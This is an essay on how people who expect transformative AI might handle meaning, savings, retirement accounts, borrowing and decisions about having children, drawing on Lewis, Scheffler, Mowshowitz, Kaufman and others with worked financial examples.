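People who give this advice often quote C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer. In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, Lewis (1948) told readers to live as they would have lived when plague came to London almost every year. He argued that they were all going to die anyway, often unpleasantly, and that scientists had only added one more way to die. If the bomb came, he wanted people to be doing "sensible and human things" at the time, such as working, listening to music, bathing the children and playing darts over a pint.

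Julia Wise quotes the passage in her essay *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She finds it useful, but thinks it gives too little weight to trying hard to prevent a future in which everyone is destroyed. The comparison with plague obscures this, because sixteenth-century Londoners could do little about the plague, whereas people decide whether to launch missiles or build dangerous AI.

Lewis partly answers her in less familiar parts of the essay. He accepted that the bomb might end civilisation as well as individual lives, and that whether human action hastens the end "concerns us very much". But he thought all life would eventually die out as the universe ran down, so he couldn't get very excited about an earlier date. A reader of an online copy replied that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner makes a considerable difference. Lewis also held that people should never put survival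 first, even the survival of the species, and that those who care about something more than civilisation are the most likely to preserve it. This limits what people may do to survive, but gives them little guidance on preventing a disaster.

His advice about attention holds up better. Dreading a bomb does nothing to stop it and spoils the time that is left. Someone can campaign for AI safety all day and still play darts in the evening.

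### Where the premium is high

Almost everything Lewis listed is worth doing for its own sake, so a catastrophe next year would not make tonight's game of darts a waste of time.

If catastrophe comes, the loss from having lived normally is mainly the time people spent on things they endured only for a later reward, such as a miserable job that would lead to a better one in ten years, or weekend shifts to pay for a comfortable old age. A simple test is whether the person would stop at once if the reward were cancelled. Work that pays this month's rent isn't part of the loss, even if it is dull, because the person needs somewhere to live until the catastrophe.

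How much someone loses by living a normal life therefore depends on how they spend their time. Take two people who are awake for 112 hours a week and have five years left. One spends 10 of those hours on things they dislike and do only for a distant reward. Over five years, this comes to 2,600 hours, or about 23 weeks of waking time, which is little to give up for insurance. The other spends 50 hours a week in a long training programme they hate. They lose 13,000 hours, or more than two of their five years, which is a lot to give up for the same insurance.

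People can also have some pleasures sooner at little cost. Mowshowitz, who rejects most drastic changes, recommends doing the most important items on a bucket list early. Suppose someone could take a £3,000 trip now or in eight years. If their savings grow by 3% a year after inflation, going now leaves them £800 poorer after eight years than waiting would. With a 20% chance that a catastrophe will come first and make the money useless, going now is the better choice if the trip is worth more than about £3,200 to them, as it would be to almost anyone keen to go. At a 5% chance, the trip would have to be worth more than about £15,200.

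Wise has made this kind of change with her children, trying to be "more grasshopper, less ant" by hugging them more and traveling more, even when they miss school. A participant in the discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* was still saving for retirement but spending more freely on quality of life and throwing more parties for loved ones. If the forecast is wrong, the participant will have somewhat less money but will have spent more time with loved ones.

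### Whimsy and slowness

The writer of *Dying with Whimsy* expects AI to transform the world within one to four years and puts the odds of doom at about 50:50. The writer used to believe in delaying gratification, saving hard to retire early and never doing anything embarrassing, but now thinks that worrying only about such things looks like a terrible waste with so little time left. The piece recommends that people take the trip they want, sing karaoke, spend money on things that improve their lives and wear the cat ears they always wanted.

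Much of this advice does little harm if the forecast is wrong. The writer warns against physical danger and recklessness because things may turn out fine, admits that the timeline could be about ten years longer, and thinks that too much self-denial is a mistake even in normal times. This advice is therefore closer to Mowshowitz's than it looks. They differ more over reputation. The writer used to take the maxim "don't burn bridges" too seriously, but makes an exception for people in fields such as politics and law, while Mowshowitz counts burned bridges among the main downsides of acting on a forecast.

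Mowshowitz argues that dropping everything to have a good time doesn't work. The fun might last a month or perhaps a year, he thinks, but then it "rings hollow" and dread of the future sets in. He is predicting his own reaction and adds that people differ. His prediction applies to living for pleasure alone, which *Dying with Whimsy* doesn't recommend, since its writer also wants people to do useful work on AI risk.

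Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, defends changing very little in *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*. She describes living in both a Fast World, where people expect AI to transform everything within a few years, and a Slow World, where it is fine to waste a day because there will always be more. She thinks people trying to reduce AI risk should work in the Fast World but not live there.

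Some of Sarah's reasons are familiar ones. People who think time is running out may spend money, have sex or get drunk in ways they later regret, and she simply likes coffee in bed on Sundays and the same pub every other weekend. But she also worries about how the forecast affects her feelings for other people. When a friend gets engaged, being happy for them means picturing decades of marriage, and she doesn't want "an unspoken countdown" running in her head. She doesn't want to pity teenagers on their way to school either, for preparing for a future she doubts they will have.

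Sarah admits that this is a form of denial and says she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can. That harms her if it makes her slow to act on a warning. Her example also raises a problem for the cheap-insurance argument. She can enjoy a friend's engagement party as it happens, but part of the pleasure depends on believing that there will be years to come.

### When the future is part of the point

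The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks a great many activities depend on the future in this way. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which became part of the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked his audience to imagine that they would live out a normal lifespan, but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after we die.

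He expects that many projects would then seem less worthwhile. His main example is cancer research. Researchers are happy to work on a cure that may not come in their lifetime, so their own deaths don't make the work pointless. But it would be pointless if everyone else died soon afterwards, because there would be little time to find the cure and hardly anyone to benefit from it.

Horror at the deaths of loved ones might explain this reaction, so Scheffler turns to a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Everyone has become infertile, so humanity will die out, but nobody dies early. He finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread, and that even music, reading and good food might give less pleasure, because people think of a good life as having a place in a longer human history. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people would lose confidence in many of their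 activities.

Scheffler expects some exceptions, since people would still want relief from severe pain and friendship would still matter to them. A hotel in a game of Monopoly never mattered outside the game, so human extinction could hardly make it more pointless. People might still lose interest in games, though. Scheffler leaves open whether people who lost their motivation for other activities, such as scholarship, would be making a mistake.

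If Scheffler is right, someone who becomes convinced that humanity will soon end loses some of the value of a normal life immediately, while everyone is still alive. The insurance argument leaves out this loss because it includes only losses from the catastrophe itself.

But this isn't necessarily a reason to live differently. If despair makes a normal year and a year of travel equally less enjoyable, the normal year is still as good a choice as before. The comparison changes only if a normal life depends more on the future than the alternative does. Scheffler thinks comfort and pleasure are the pursuits least likely to suffer, which would favour the alternative. But he also doubts that people know what they would enjoy in such a world.

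His characters also know that the end is coming, whereas someone with a doom estimate of 50% doesn't. A cancer researcher with that estimate can still expect about half the benefit they otherwise would, and researchers often accept worse odds.

Susan Wolf, replying to Scheffler in *Death and the Afterlife*, doubts that people should lose heart even if the end is certain. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the news would be deeply unsettling at first but that people should eventually "snap out of it". They would still have time to create beautiful things, gain wisdom and help each other.

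In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman also separates how people would react from how they should. He imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, no one will photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman sees no reason for her to value the work less. If he is right, the same reasoning applies to darts and Sunday coffee.

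He accepts that cancer research would lose much of its value. But he argues that most people work mainly for the benefit of those already alive, and that the rest could switch to projects such as fighting global poverty, which might make their lives as worthwhile as they had expected. This reply suits infertility better than AI, because Timmerman assumes that most people have many years left and that society keeps functioning. A researcher who expects to die in three years may not have time to become good at something new. He also suggests that people in a doomed world would be free to use up the Earth's resources for their own comfort, which would be terrible advice for anyone who is only fairly sure of doom.

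Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, agrees with Scheffler that people can reasonably care more about humanity's future than about themselves and their loved ones. Scheffler stresses contributing to humanity, but Metz thinks the reason is attachment to it. If Metz is right, the researcher who moves into poverty relief has found useful work but still faces the loss.

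Timmerman, too, thinks some grief would be appropriate even for people whose lives turn out just as well. In another of his examples, a family spends years preparing to visit the Louvre, which burns down the night before they get there. They have a better holiday than the one they had planned, but they are still right to be sad about the Louvre. Someone who has always wanted to raise children in a world like the one they grew up in could similarly mourn that life, even if they expect AI to bring abundance and a far better one. Keeping a normal routine in the meantime wouldn't prevent this loss, because abundance would also end that way of life.

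The physicist Richard Feynman experienced something close to what Scheffler describes. In an essay for worried members of the effective altruism community, Catherine Low quotes his account of the time shortly after he worked on the atomic bomb. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy because the work seemed useless. Almost forty years later, he was glad they "had the sense to go ahead".

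The story is weaker evidence for carrying on than it seems, since nobody would have been around to tell it if the war had killed everyone. Feynman was wrong about how likely war was, but if it had come, the bridge would have been as useless as he thought. A nurse whose patients get better this week has much less reason to feel that her work is pointless than an engineer designing a bridge to last a century. But acting on a wrong forecast would also have hurt other people, because if every engineer who feared a war had stopped building, the people who lived through those forty years would have had fewer bridges.

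## Should people who expect transformative AI save, spend or borrow?

People put money into retirement savings now and get most of the benefit decades later. How much they benefit depends on which of the four outcomes happens.

People will still need savings in an ordinary future, because an American who retires with none will depend mainly on Social Security, the state pension. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, puts the average payment at about $2,170 a month in 2027 and adds that the funds behind it may run out in 2034. Savings are useless after extinction, and their value in the abundant and disrupted futures is harder to judge.

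Elon Musk's advice to stop saving assumes that AI will bring abundance. *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement* (Schrager, 2026) argues that people would still need to save in every future Schrager considers likely. If AI resembles railways or electricity, it will make people richer only gradually, since growth averaged just under 2% a year from 1850 to 1929 despite those inventions. Share prices would rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI does much more and cures cancer, people will have more years of retirement to pay for, and human carers will probably cost more. If AI disappoints, share prices could fall and stay low for years, while governments struggle to pay what they have promised. Schrager therefore regards saving as a hedge against not knowing which of these will happen.

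Her best case is much less extreme than Musk's, because people in it still pay other people to look after them. Her list doesn't include a future in which machines soon do all work, so it leaves out what some people expect. She accepts that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but thinks this is too unlikely to affect anyone's retirement plans. It does matter to someone who puts the probability at 50%. That person may still want a hedge, but hedging costs money, and they can't work out how much to spend on it just from being uncertain.

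Savings could be worth most in a disrupted future. Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, imagines a worker in the United Arab Emirates whose monthly bills fall by 100 dirhams because of AI, but who also gets fewer shifts and takes home 400 dirhams less. The household is left 300 dirhams a month worse off. Musk has proposed a "universal high income" for a world with less paid work, but Varghese asks which country would pay it to someone who works in the Emirates and retires elsewhere.

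Savings help this worker only if they can keep their property after losing their wages. If banks or courts also fail, the savings may be lost too.

Even a future that ends in abundance may include a difficult period first. One reader of an online essay against retirement saving imagined a time when AI can cure most diseases but treatment is still scarce, and clinics favour richer patients. Money could then buy decades of life, but the reader didn't know whether this period would last one year or twenty.

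### Stop, save less or save more

People who expect transformative AI have drawn three conclusions about saving. Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo stopped saving. Others save more than before because they fear losing their wages. In March 2025, David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies global catastrophes, proposed that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they plan to retire, and save that percentage of what they would save in a normal world. Someone who would normally save $10,000 a year and sees a 40% chance of retiring before transformative AI arrives would save $4,000.

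This method is easy to apply, but it treats savings as worthless in every future with transformative AI. Denkenberger acknowledges that this is too simple. Governments might pay no basic income, or one that people find too small, so his early calculations suggested saving somewhat more. Suppose the 60% chance of transformative AI consists of 25% abundance, 20% extinction and 15% disruption in which property survives. Savings would then be useful in 55% of futures, and the same method would give $5,500.

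The rule also works poorly for older people. Someone who retires next year will almost certainly do so before transformative AI arrives, so under the rule they should save nearly the full amount. But their retirement may last thirty years, and AI could make the money useless in the third year.

Denkenberger made exceptions for people whose employers match their contributions generously and for people who expect to lose their jobs soon, although he thought flexibility might help the second group more than savings. He also disagreed with the advice to spend the spare money on a bucket list. He argued that most of those things will become cheaper if AI goes well, so he would rather people gave the money to charity while it can still make a difference. A reader pointed him to Joel Becker's financial life model, which allows for AI, and he called it far better than his own rule.

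Kokotajlo had a very short timeline but still gave more than a 10% chance that expert-level AI would not arrive until after 2050, so under the rule he should save at least a tenth of the normal amount. If the normal amount is $10,000 a year, saving $1,000 a year at 7% growth would give him about $58,000 by 2050. For someone with nothing else to live on, the formal saving rule suggests saving more, about a fifth of the normal amount if γ = 1 and nearly two-thirds if γ = 3.

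A 10% chance is worth saving for if a person is starting from nothing. But Kokotajlo is spending money he already has, which is reasonable if what remains would support him in the unlikely event that he grows old in an ordinary world.

### Will capital matter more when labour matters less?

One argument for saving more is that people would need something to live on if nobody needed their work. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will still matter after artificial general intelligence (AGI), contrary to a common view, because AI that replaces workers makes factories and data centres more important relative to people. This strengthens whoever already has power. The essay's main concern is that societies will have less reason to look after people whose labour they no longer need, and it is less about personal savings than readers often assume.

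Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital and labour currently complement each other. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so when rich people accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. This has helped keep capital's share of income in developed countries between 20% and 40%.

Robots that can do every job would break this link. Even with a billion robots, another would still be useful because it wouldn't need a worker to operate it. As robots multiplied, the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%, and people who owned nothing would earn almost nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

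Trammell and Patel advise people who want a noticeable share of future wealth to accumulate capital as early as possible and take unusually large risks, even though they will probably lose everything. That advice is for people who care how their wealth compares with other people's. It is terrible advice for someone who only wants to be able to pay the rent, because they would probably lose the money they need.

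In his reply, *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from its assumptions but finds the assumptions absurd. They require humans to stay in control and keep owning most of the capital, and governments to respect property on an enormous scale, even though AI systems far more capable than people might take that property. If humans stay in control, the world will be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. In his view, people without capital would then depend on public or private charity, and would die without it.

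Savings protect someone only if humans stay in control, property rights survive, and governments fail to share the wealth. One participant in an online discussion of AI preparation pointed out how narrow this range of outcomes is. Power must be concentrated enough to shut billions of people out of the new wealth, but not so concentrated that those who hold it can also take a small investor's shares.

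Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes a similar point in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He describes the futures in which oligarchs own everything as a "tiny shoreline" between a vast ocean of annihilation and a vast continent of plenty for everyone. He thinks the fear of a "permanent underclass" preys on well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry they won't be rich enough.

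Alexander is describing a permanent condition, but five years without wages before the government starts paying a basic income would be enough to ruin a household. This is a better reason for an ordinary person to save, because their savings can cover much of a five-year gap.

Suppose someone needs $30,000 a year to live on and will lose all their wages in ten years. Until then, their savings grow by 7% a year.

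| Saved each year | Total paid in | Savings after ten years | Years of living costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| $4,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 | 1.8 |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $138,000 | 4.6 |
| $15,000 | $150,000 | $207,000 | 6.9 |

The savings wouldn't replace wages permanently. A common rule of thumb is that people can safely withdraw 4% of their savings a year, so an income of $30,000 a year requires $750,000. Someone saving $15,000 a year would need about 22 years to reach that with investment returns. If they thought they had only five years, saving would be more urgent, but they would have to save $130,000 a year, which few people can do.

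Higher returns could change this. Trammell and Patel think interest rates in a fully automated economy will probably be many times higher than 5%. At 20%, savings of $150,000 would pay $30,000 a year indefinitely, so the person in the bottom row could live on their returns, but the one saving $4,000 a year still couldn't. But small investors might not get such returns. The share of US corporate capital held by private companies, which most people can't invest in, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

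Some people therefore buy shares in publicly traded AI companies. If AI takes their jobs, the shares should rise. If AI disappoints, the shares may fall, but the buyers will probably still have jobs. This hedge is sensible in principle, but *Hedging the Singularity* shows that other investors' demand for the same protection pushes up the price of the shares. Mowshowitz objected in 2023 that buying them can help AI companies raise money and so speed up the technology that the buyer fears. He made an exception for most of the very large technology companies, which have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they spend.

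### What ten years without saving would cost

The cost of stopping depends on how long the mistake lasts. If someone skips $10,000 a year in savings for ten years and would have earned 7%, they will have about $138,000 less, of which $38,000 is lost growth. Even if they then go back to saving normally, the gap will grow to about $535,000 after twenty more years, or roughly $220,000 in today's money if inflation is 3% a year. To close the gap by retirement, they would have to save about $13,000 a year on top of their usual $10,000 for those twenty years.

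People who stop paying into a retirement plan can also lose their employer's matching contributions. Tiarsmith estimates that someone earning $80,000 who stops could lose about $50,000 in matching contributions and growth over a decade. Invested at 7% for another twenty years, that money would grow to about $193,000.

If the catastrophe comes, the person who stopped saving was right, and had an extra $10,000 a year to spend beforehand. That could pay for several good holidays or let them take a less demanding job. For someone on a low income, it could make a hard decade tolerable, although the same person would also suffer most from reaching 67 with no savings.

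Jeff Kaufman's change of mind shows how much existing wealth matters. In 2024, he defended saving for retirement. By 2026, according to his post *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he and his wife, Julia Wise, were drawing on their savings and had given away 81% of their 2025 income. They were still paying the maximum into their retirement accounts, but he thought they should stop and donate that money too. He believed there was a critical window for keeping powerful AI from being disastrous.

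They would be financially secure even if they turned out to be wrong. Their net worth had risen 18% in a year after inflation, even with their donations. If they used savings to pay off their house, they would have about $1 million left. Kaufman calculated that withdrawing 4% a year and collecting rent from tenants would bring in around $100,000 a year before tax. A reader with far smaller savings said the post made them somewhat anxious.

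As in his "rich or dead" argument, Kaufman assumed that savings would help only if AI turned out not to matter much. But his forecast for 2028 doesn't quite fit this. He gave 10% to very bad futures, 10% to really good ones and 35% to "weird futures where we're not dead but it's not clearly good either". Savings might matter most in those weird futures. He acknowledged the risk of a bad future short of extinction, but had trouble seeing how moderately higher savings would make a large difference in one. This is plausible for someone with $1 million, but much less so for someone with $10,000, for whom another $10,000 could mean several more months of rent.

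### How locked is a retirement account?

Some people with short timelines will save but won't use a retirement account, because they don't expect to reach retirement age. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Kaufman argued that avoiding these accounts is often a mistake in the United States.

American workplace retirement accounts come in two main types. With a pre-tax 401(k), the saver pays no income tax on the money until they withdraw it. With a Roth 401(k), they pay income tax first and can later withdraw both the money and its growth tax-free. The usual age for withdrawals is 59½. Before that, the saver generally owes income tax plus an extra 10% on any untaxed money they withdraw.

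Kaufman thought the accounts were less restrictive than they sound. A saver can move a Roth 401(k) into a Roth IRA (individual retirement account) and withdraw their original contributions without tax or penalty, though they may have to leave their job first. Retirement accounts also have two protections that ordinary savings lack, which could matter to someone who loses their job to AI. Creditors can't take roughly the first $1.5 million in a bankruptcy, and means tests for public benefits generally ignore the money. Kaufman added that he was not a financial adviser and that the right choice depends on a person's situation.

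One reader called the post "catastrophically wrong" for using a Roth account as its example. Someone who expects AI soon may have made huge gains by investing in AI companies, so most of the account would be growth. A top-rate taxpayer who withdrew that growth before age 59½ would lose 47% of it to income tax and the early-withdrawal penalty, compared with 23.8% in an ordinary investment account. Each dollar of growth would therefore be worth 44% more outside the Roth. People can avoid the penalty by taking equal payments spread over their remaining life expectancy, but someone with a forty-year schedule and only ten years left to live would never receive most of the money.

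The reader preferred pre-tax accounts. In a year with little income, a saver can move pre-tax money into a Roth IRA, pay tax on it at a low rate, and withdraw that amount five years later without penalty. Kaufman replied that in a case he had chosen to favour the reader's argument, the Roth left the saver with only slightly less money than an ordinary account.

Suppose a middle-income saver invests $10,000 of salary at 7% a year. They pay 24% income tax, both now and later, and 15% tax on gains in an ordinary account, due only when they sell.

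| Account | Emptied after 10 years, before age 59½ | Emptied after 30 years, after age 59½ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investment account | $13,850 | $50,320 |
| Pre-tax 401(k) | $12,980 | $57,850 |
| Roth 401(k) | $12,450 | $57,850 |

If the saver is right about AI and needs all the money after ten years, the pre-tax account leaves them 6% worse off than the ordinary one, and the Roth leaves them 10% worse off. Those losses are fairly small, and smaller than the 15% gain either account gives them over the ordinary one if they are wrong and reach retirement.

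Mowshowitz went further and claimed that it doesn't take many years for the tax advantages to outweigh the penalty. In this example it takes about 31, although yearly tax on dividends in the ordinary account would shorten that. His claim is much more accurate for someone who empties the pre-tax account after losing their job. If their income tax rate has fallen to 12%, they keep $15,340 after ten years, more than the ordinary account would leave them even if its gains were tax-free. An employer's match makes an even bigger difference. With a match of 50 cents per dollar, a pre-tax saver who pays the full 24% and the penalty still keeps about $19,500.

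A short AI timeline is a weak reason for an American to turn down an employer's matching retirement contributions. It is a better reason to also keep some savings outside the retirement account, because someone who loses their job may need cash before they can arrange a transfer.

These rules are specific to the United States, and Congress sometimes changes the details. British savers generally can't access a private pension before 55, or 57 from April 2028, and may owe up to 55% tax on money they withdraw sooner. For someone in Britain who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2030s, this age limit is a much stronger argument against contributing more than their employer will match.

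### Borrowing

Mowshowitz advises against borrowing as much as possible to spend now, even for people who expect money to be useless soon, though he makes an exception for a mortgage. Suppose a loan falls due in 2033. A borrower who intends to repay it if the world still exists has to keep enough money available, so the loan gives them little extra freedom. If they spend everything and the forecast is off by a few years, they are in serious trouble.

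He applied this even to Eliezer Yudkowsky's views. As he summarised them in 2023, AGI could come very soon, seemed inevitable by 2050 unless civilisation collapsed, and would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who believed all of that could still easily be alive when the loan came due. He thought borrowing would make sense only for someone who was very confident that the world would change drastically very soon and who had a good use for the money.

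Borrowing to spend is worthwhile if the borrower is likely enough to be dead or too rich to notice the repayment when it comes due. How likely depends on the loan. Someone who borrows $10,000 at 8% a year and repays it all after seven years will owe about $17,100. If a dollar is worth as much to them then as now, the chance of one of those outcomes must be above 42%. If a dollar is worth twice as much to them by then, perhaps because they are earning less, the chance must be above 71%.

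The risk of disruption matters even more for borrowers than for savers. Extinction cancels a debt and abundance makes it trivial, but someone who loses their job still owes the money. Suppose a borrower sees a 50% chance of extinction before the loan is due and a 50% chance of an ordinary future. The expected cost of repayment is about 86 cents per dollar borrowed, so the loan is worth taking. If 10 percentage points shift from the ordinary future to a disrupted one in which money is five times as valuable to them, the expected cost rises to $1.54 and the loan is no longer worth taking, even though their doom estimate is still 50%.

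Most loans are also less generous than this one because repayments start in the first month. If the world ends six years into a seven-year loan, the borrower avoids only the last year of payments.

Mortgages require monthly payments too, but Mowshowitz makes an exception for them because they offer low interest, favourable tax treatment and fixed rates that can last for decades. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) also suggests that long-term, fixed-rate debt might be profitable in an AI boom, while recommending large savings in case wages collapse. If rapid growth pushes up interest rates, someone with an old mortgage can keep paying the old rate while earning more on their investments. This benefit depends on a boom, so it doesn't help someone whose main fear is extinction. Borrowers must also keep up the payments until the boom arrives, and they could lose their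 jobs first.

Buying a house ties up money and makes it harder to move. Kaufman is keeping his fixed-rate mortgage but plans no expensive building work, to keep his options open. A reader in Brazil suggested that he pay off the mortgage in case AI caused chaos in the banking system and he had to prove what he owned. Kaufman thought this unlikely and expected that in most disasters people would keep the houses they were living in.

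Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is an especially poor investment for an automated future. It can't be used to build robots or run computers, and much of its value comes either from an ageing building or from being near other people's jobs. Land may eventually become very valuable, but the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so land alone explains little of what buyers pay. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. If prices fall, a family that was counting on selling its house to pay for retirement could lose most of its savings, though a family that plans to stay may not mind much, because it can still live there without paying rent.

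## Should they have children, and when?

Decisions about having children are harder to reverse than decisions about saving. Someone who stops saving at 30 can start again at 35 and lose only some investment growth, but nobody can undo having a child, and people who put it off may find they have left it too late. Chappel (2026) points out in *Are Fewer Children the Future?* that many people who want children are already struggling to conceive. A child also has interests of their own and can't consent beforehand to being born.

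In September 2026, warnings from AI insiders about human extinction spread on social media. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother of three who read them on her phone just after hugging her four-year-old goodbye. She had studied AI's effects on jobs and knew the policy debate well, but she said, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother." The discussion is much older on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. *Should you have children?* reviews 26 posts there about family planning, going back to 2010.

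Some arguments are about the child, some about the parents' own lives, and some about their work. Resolving one of these questions may not resolve the others.

### Is it fair to the child?

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people should still have children. He would much rather exist for a short time than not at all, and he thinks children make the world better even if it then ends. Julia Wise agrees in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024). It seems clear to her that a reasonably happy life that ends early is better than no life. She thinks most children are having a pretty good time by about age one, so even another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

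Happy children would naturally say this, so their answer mostly shows that they are happy, but that is most of what Wise's argument needs. She also mentioned evidence that people are happiest in youth and old age. Readers pointed her to analyses that found no such pattern, but her argument doesn't require children to be happier than adults.

Other people want children but have decided against them for the child's sake. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay would have loved healthy children who outlived their parent by many years, but no longer expected that to happen. Another opponent argued that nobody chooses to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten, however much they want a baby.

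A doom estimate is less certain than that. If the risk of extinction is 3% a year, a child born today has a 58% chance of reaching 18, ignoring other dangers. At 10% a year, the chance is 15%. For most of history, around half of all children died before 15, so a 58% chance would not have shocked parents in earlier centuries. But few of them had reliable contraception or knew of anywhere that children fared better.

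A participant in *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?* also pointed out that smallpox killed some children and spared others, while an AI catastrophe would kill them all together. Parents of four children who each had an independent 50% chance of surviving could be 94% sure that at least one would grow up. If the children all survive or die together, having more of them doesn't raise that chance above 50%. This matters more to the parents than to any one child, whose own chance is 50% either way.

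The person who asked the question in that discussion was distressed and feared that a child's happiness would be false without hope for the future. Several parents strongly disagreed. One remembered enjoying books and games as a child without thinking about the future. Samuel Scheffler's doubts about activities that depend on humanity's survival apply best to adult projects such as cancer research and hardly to a four-year-old's sandcastle. They may apply to a 16-year-old who has already chosen a career.

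AI is often only one fear among several. In *Maybe Baby*, Oliver (2026) recounts a conversation with a couple who would be happy never to have grandchildren and would understand if their children thought it cruel to have kids. They cited war, pandemics, climate change, AI and the cost of housing. Oliver asked whether they really expected the future to be worse than the Black Death or the Second World War. This is a fair reply to someone who fears hardship, because many people born in terrible times were glad to have lived, but it is weaker against a fear of extinction, since neither disaster came close to killing everyone.

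### Can parents wrong someone by creating them?

It is hard to say what a child could complain of if their life is short but good. If their parents had decided against having a baby, the child would never have existed, so the decision to have one did not deprive the child of a longer life.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl has a baby and, because she is so young, gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and given that child a better start. Her actual child has a life worth living and is no worse off than if she had waited. Yet most people think she had a good reason to wait.

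Parfit suggested comparing the child a couple could have now with the child they could have later. He argued that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This gives a reason to wait to couples who believe the danger from AI will end within five years, in either catastrophe or safety, because a child born afterwards would probably live longer than one born now.

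The principle doesn't help a couple choosing between one child and none, because those options lead to different numbers of people. Many people believe it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to be miserable, but that nobody has a duty to create a happy one. On that view, Mowshowitz and Wise have shown at most that having the child is permissible, and the decision then depends on what the parents want.

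Some philosophers think parents can wrong a child by exposing them to a serious risk of harm without their consent, even if the child's life is worth living. But every child faces some risk of terrible illness or injury, so this argument counts against having children at any time. Someone who thinks having a baby was fine in 2015 but would be unfair now needs a narrower claim, that AI has raised the risk above an acceptable level. People already make this kind of judgement about serious hereditary diseases and can reasonably make it about AI, but they need to say roughly what level of risk is acceptable.

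### Outcomes worse than death

Wise assumed the worst case was death. She said she hadn't properly thought through a dystopia or a "torture scenario", and that anyone unsure about having children should think about it more than she had. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay was very averse to having children because of such scenarios.

Suppose a terrible future would be 100 times as bad for the child as an ordinary happy life is good. A 1% chance of it would slightly outweigh a 99% chance of a happy life, but if the chance were 0.1%, the likely happy life would easily outweigh it. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to tell 1% from 0.1%, and the figure of 100 is just as uncertain.

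Published warnings about "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, are of limited help in deciding whether to have a child. People who study these risks sometimes call them about as likely as extinction, but the term also covers futures in which people spread wild animals to other planets, or in which computer programs suffer. Such futures might be dreadful without harming a child born in 2027. The relevant risk is that AI keeps people alive and makes them suffer, which many participants in these discussions considered very unlikely. A parent who weighs such a remote possibility should also weigh the chance of an abundant future in which the child has an extremely long and happy life.

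A much more ordinary worry is that the child will grow up to find no work. In *Would you have a baby in 2024?*, the questioner cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had wondered whether the last person employable at intellectual work had already been born. One participant replied that every parent already takes a similar risk, because any child may have an intellectual disability, and that people who would love that child are ready for one who can't compete with AI. This is a good reason to think the child would be loved, but it doesn't address who would support them. Another parent doesn't expect their daughter ever to have a job, but thinks she will have a very satisfying life in more than half of the futures that seem possible.

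### What parents stand to gain or lose

One participant in *Would you have a baby in 2024?* described having a child as basically a "freeroll", a poker term for a chance to win with nothing at stake. They reasoned that if AI goes well, the child will have a wonderful life, and if everyone dies quickly, it won't matter whether the parents had one. This is the same reasoning as Jeff Kaufman's "rich or dead" argument, and it also overlooks the years that parents and children live through before the catastrophe.

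Parents do much of the hardest work early, and many of the rewards come later. In an invented example, each of the first two years with a child leaves a parent 3 points worse off than a year without one, and each later year leaves them 2 points better off. Over the first 30 years, the parent gains a net 50 points. They are certain to have a child if they try now, but have only an 80% chance if they wait five years. Never having children always counts as zero.

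| Choice | Ordinary future | Catastrophe in 3 years | Catastrophe in 10 years | Catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child now | 50 | −4 | 10 | 30 |
| Wait five years | 40 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who has no child because they expect catastrophe in three years avoids a loss of 4 if they are right and misses out on 50 if they are wrong. If they give a 50% chance to an ordinary future, 25% to catastrophe in three years and 25% to catastrophe in ten, having a child now scores 26.5, waiting scores 20 and never having one scores 0. If the only possibilities were an ordinary future and catastrophe in three years, waiting would be better than having a child now only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 71%. Never having a child would be better than having one now only if that chance exceeded 93%.

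A short timeline can therefore be a reason to hurry. Take a 25-year-old who can wait five years without lowering their chance of having a child. In an ordinary future, having the child now and waiting five years both score 50. If catastrophe comes in ten or twenty years, a parent who waits misses five good years with the child. If it comes in three, they avoid two hard years and miss only one good year. A person who doesn't know when catastrophe will come should wait only if they think it is probably very near.

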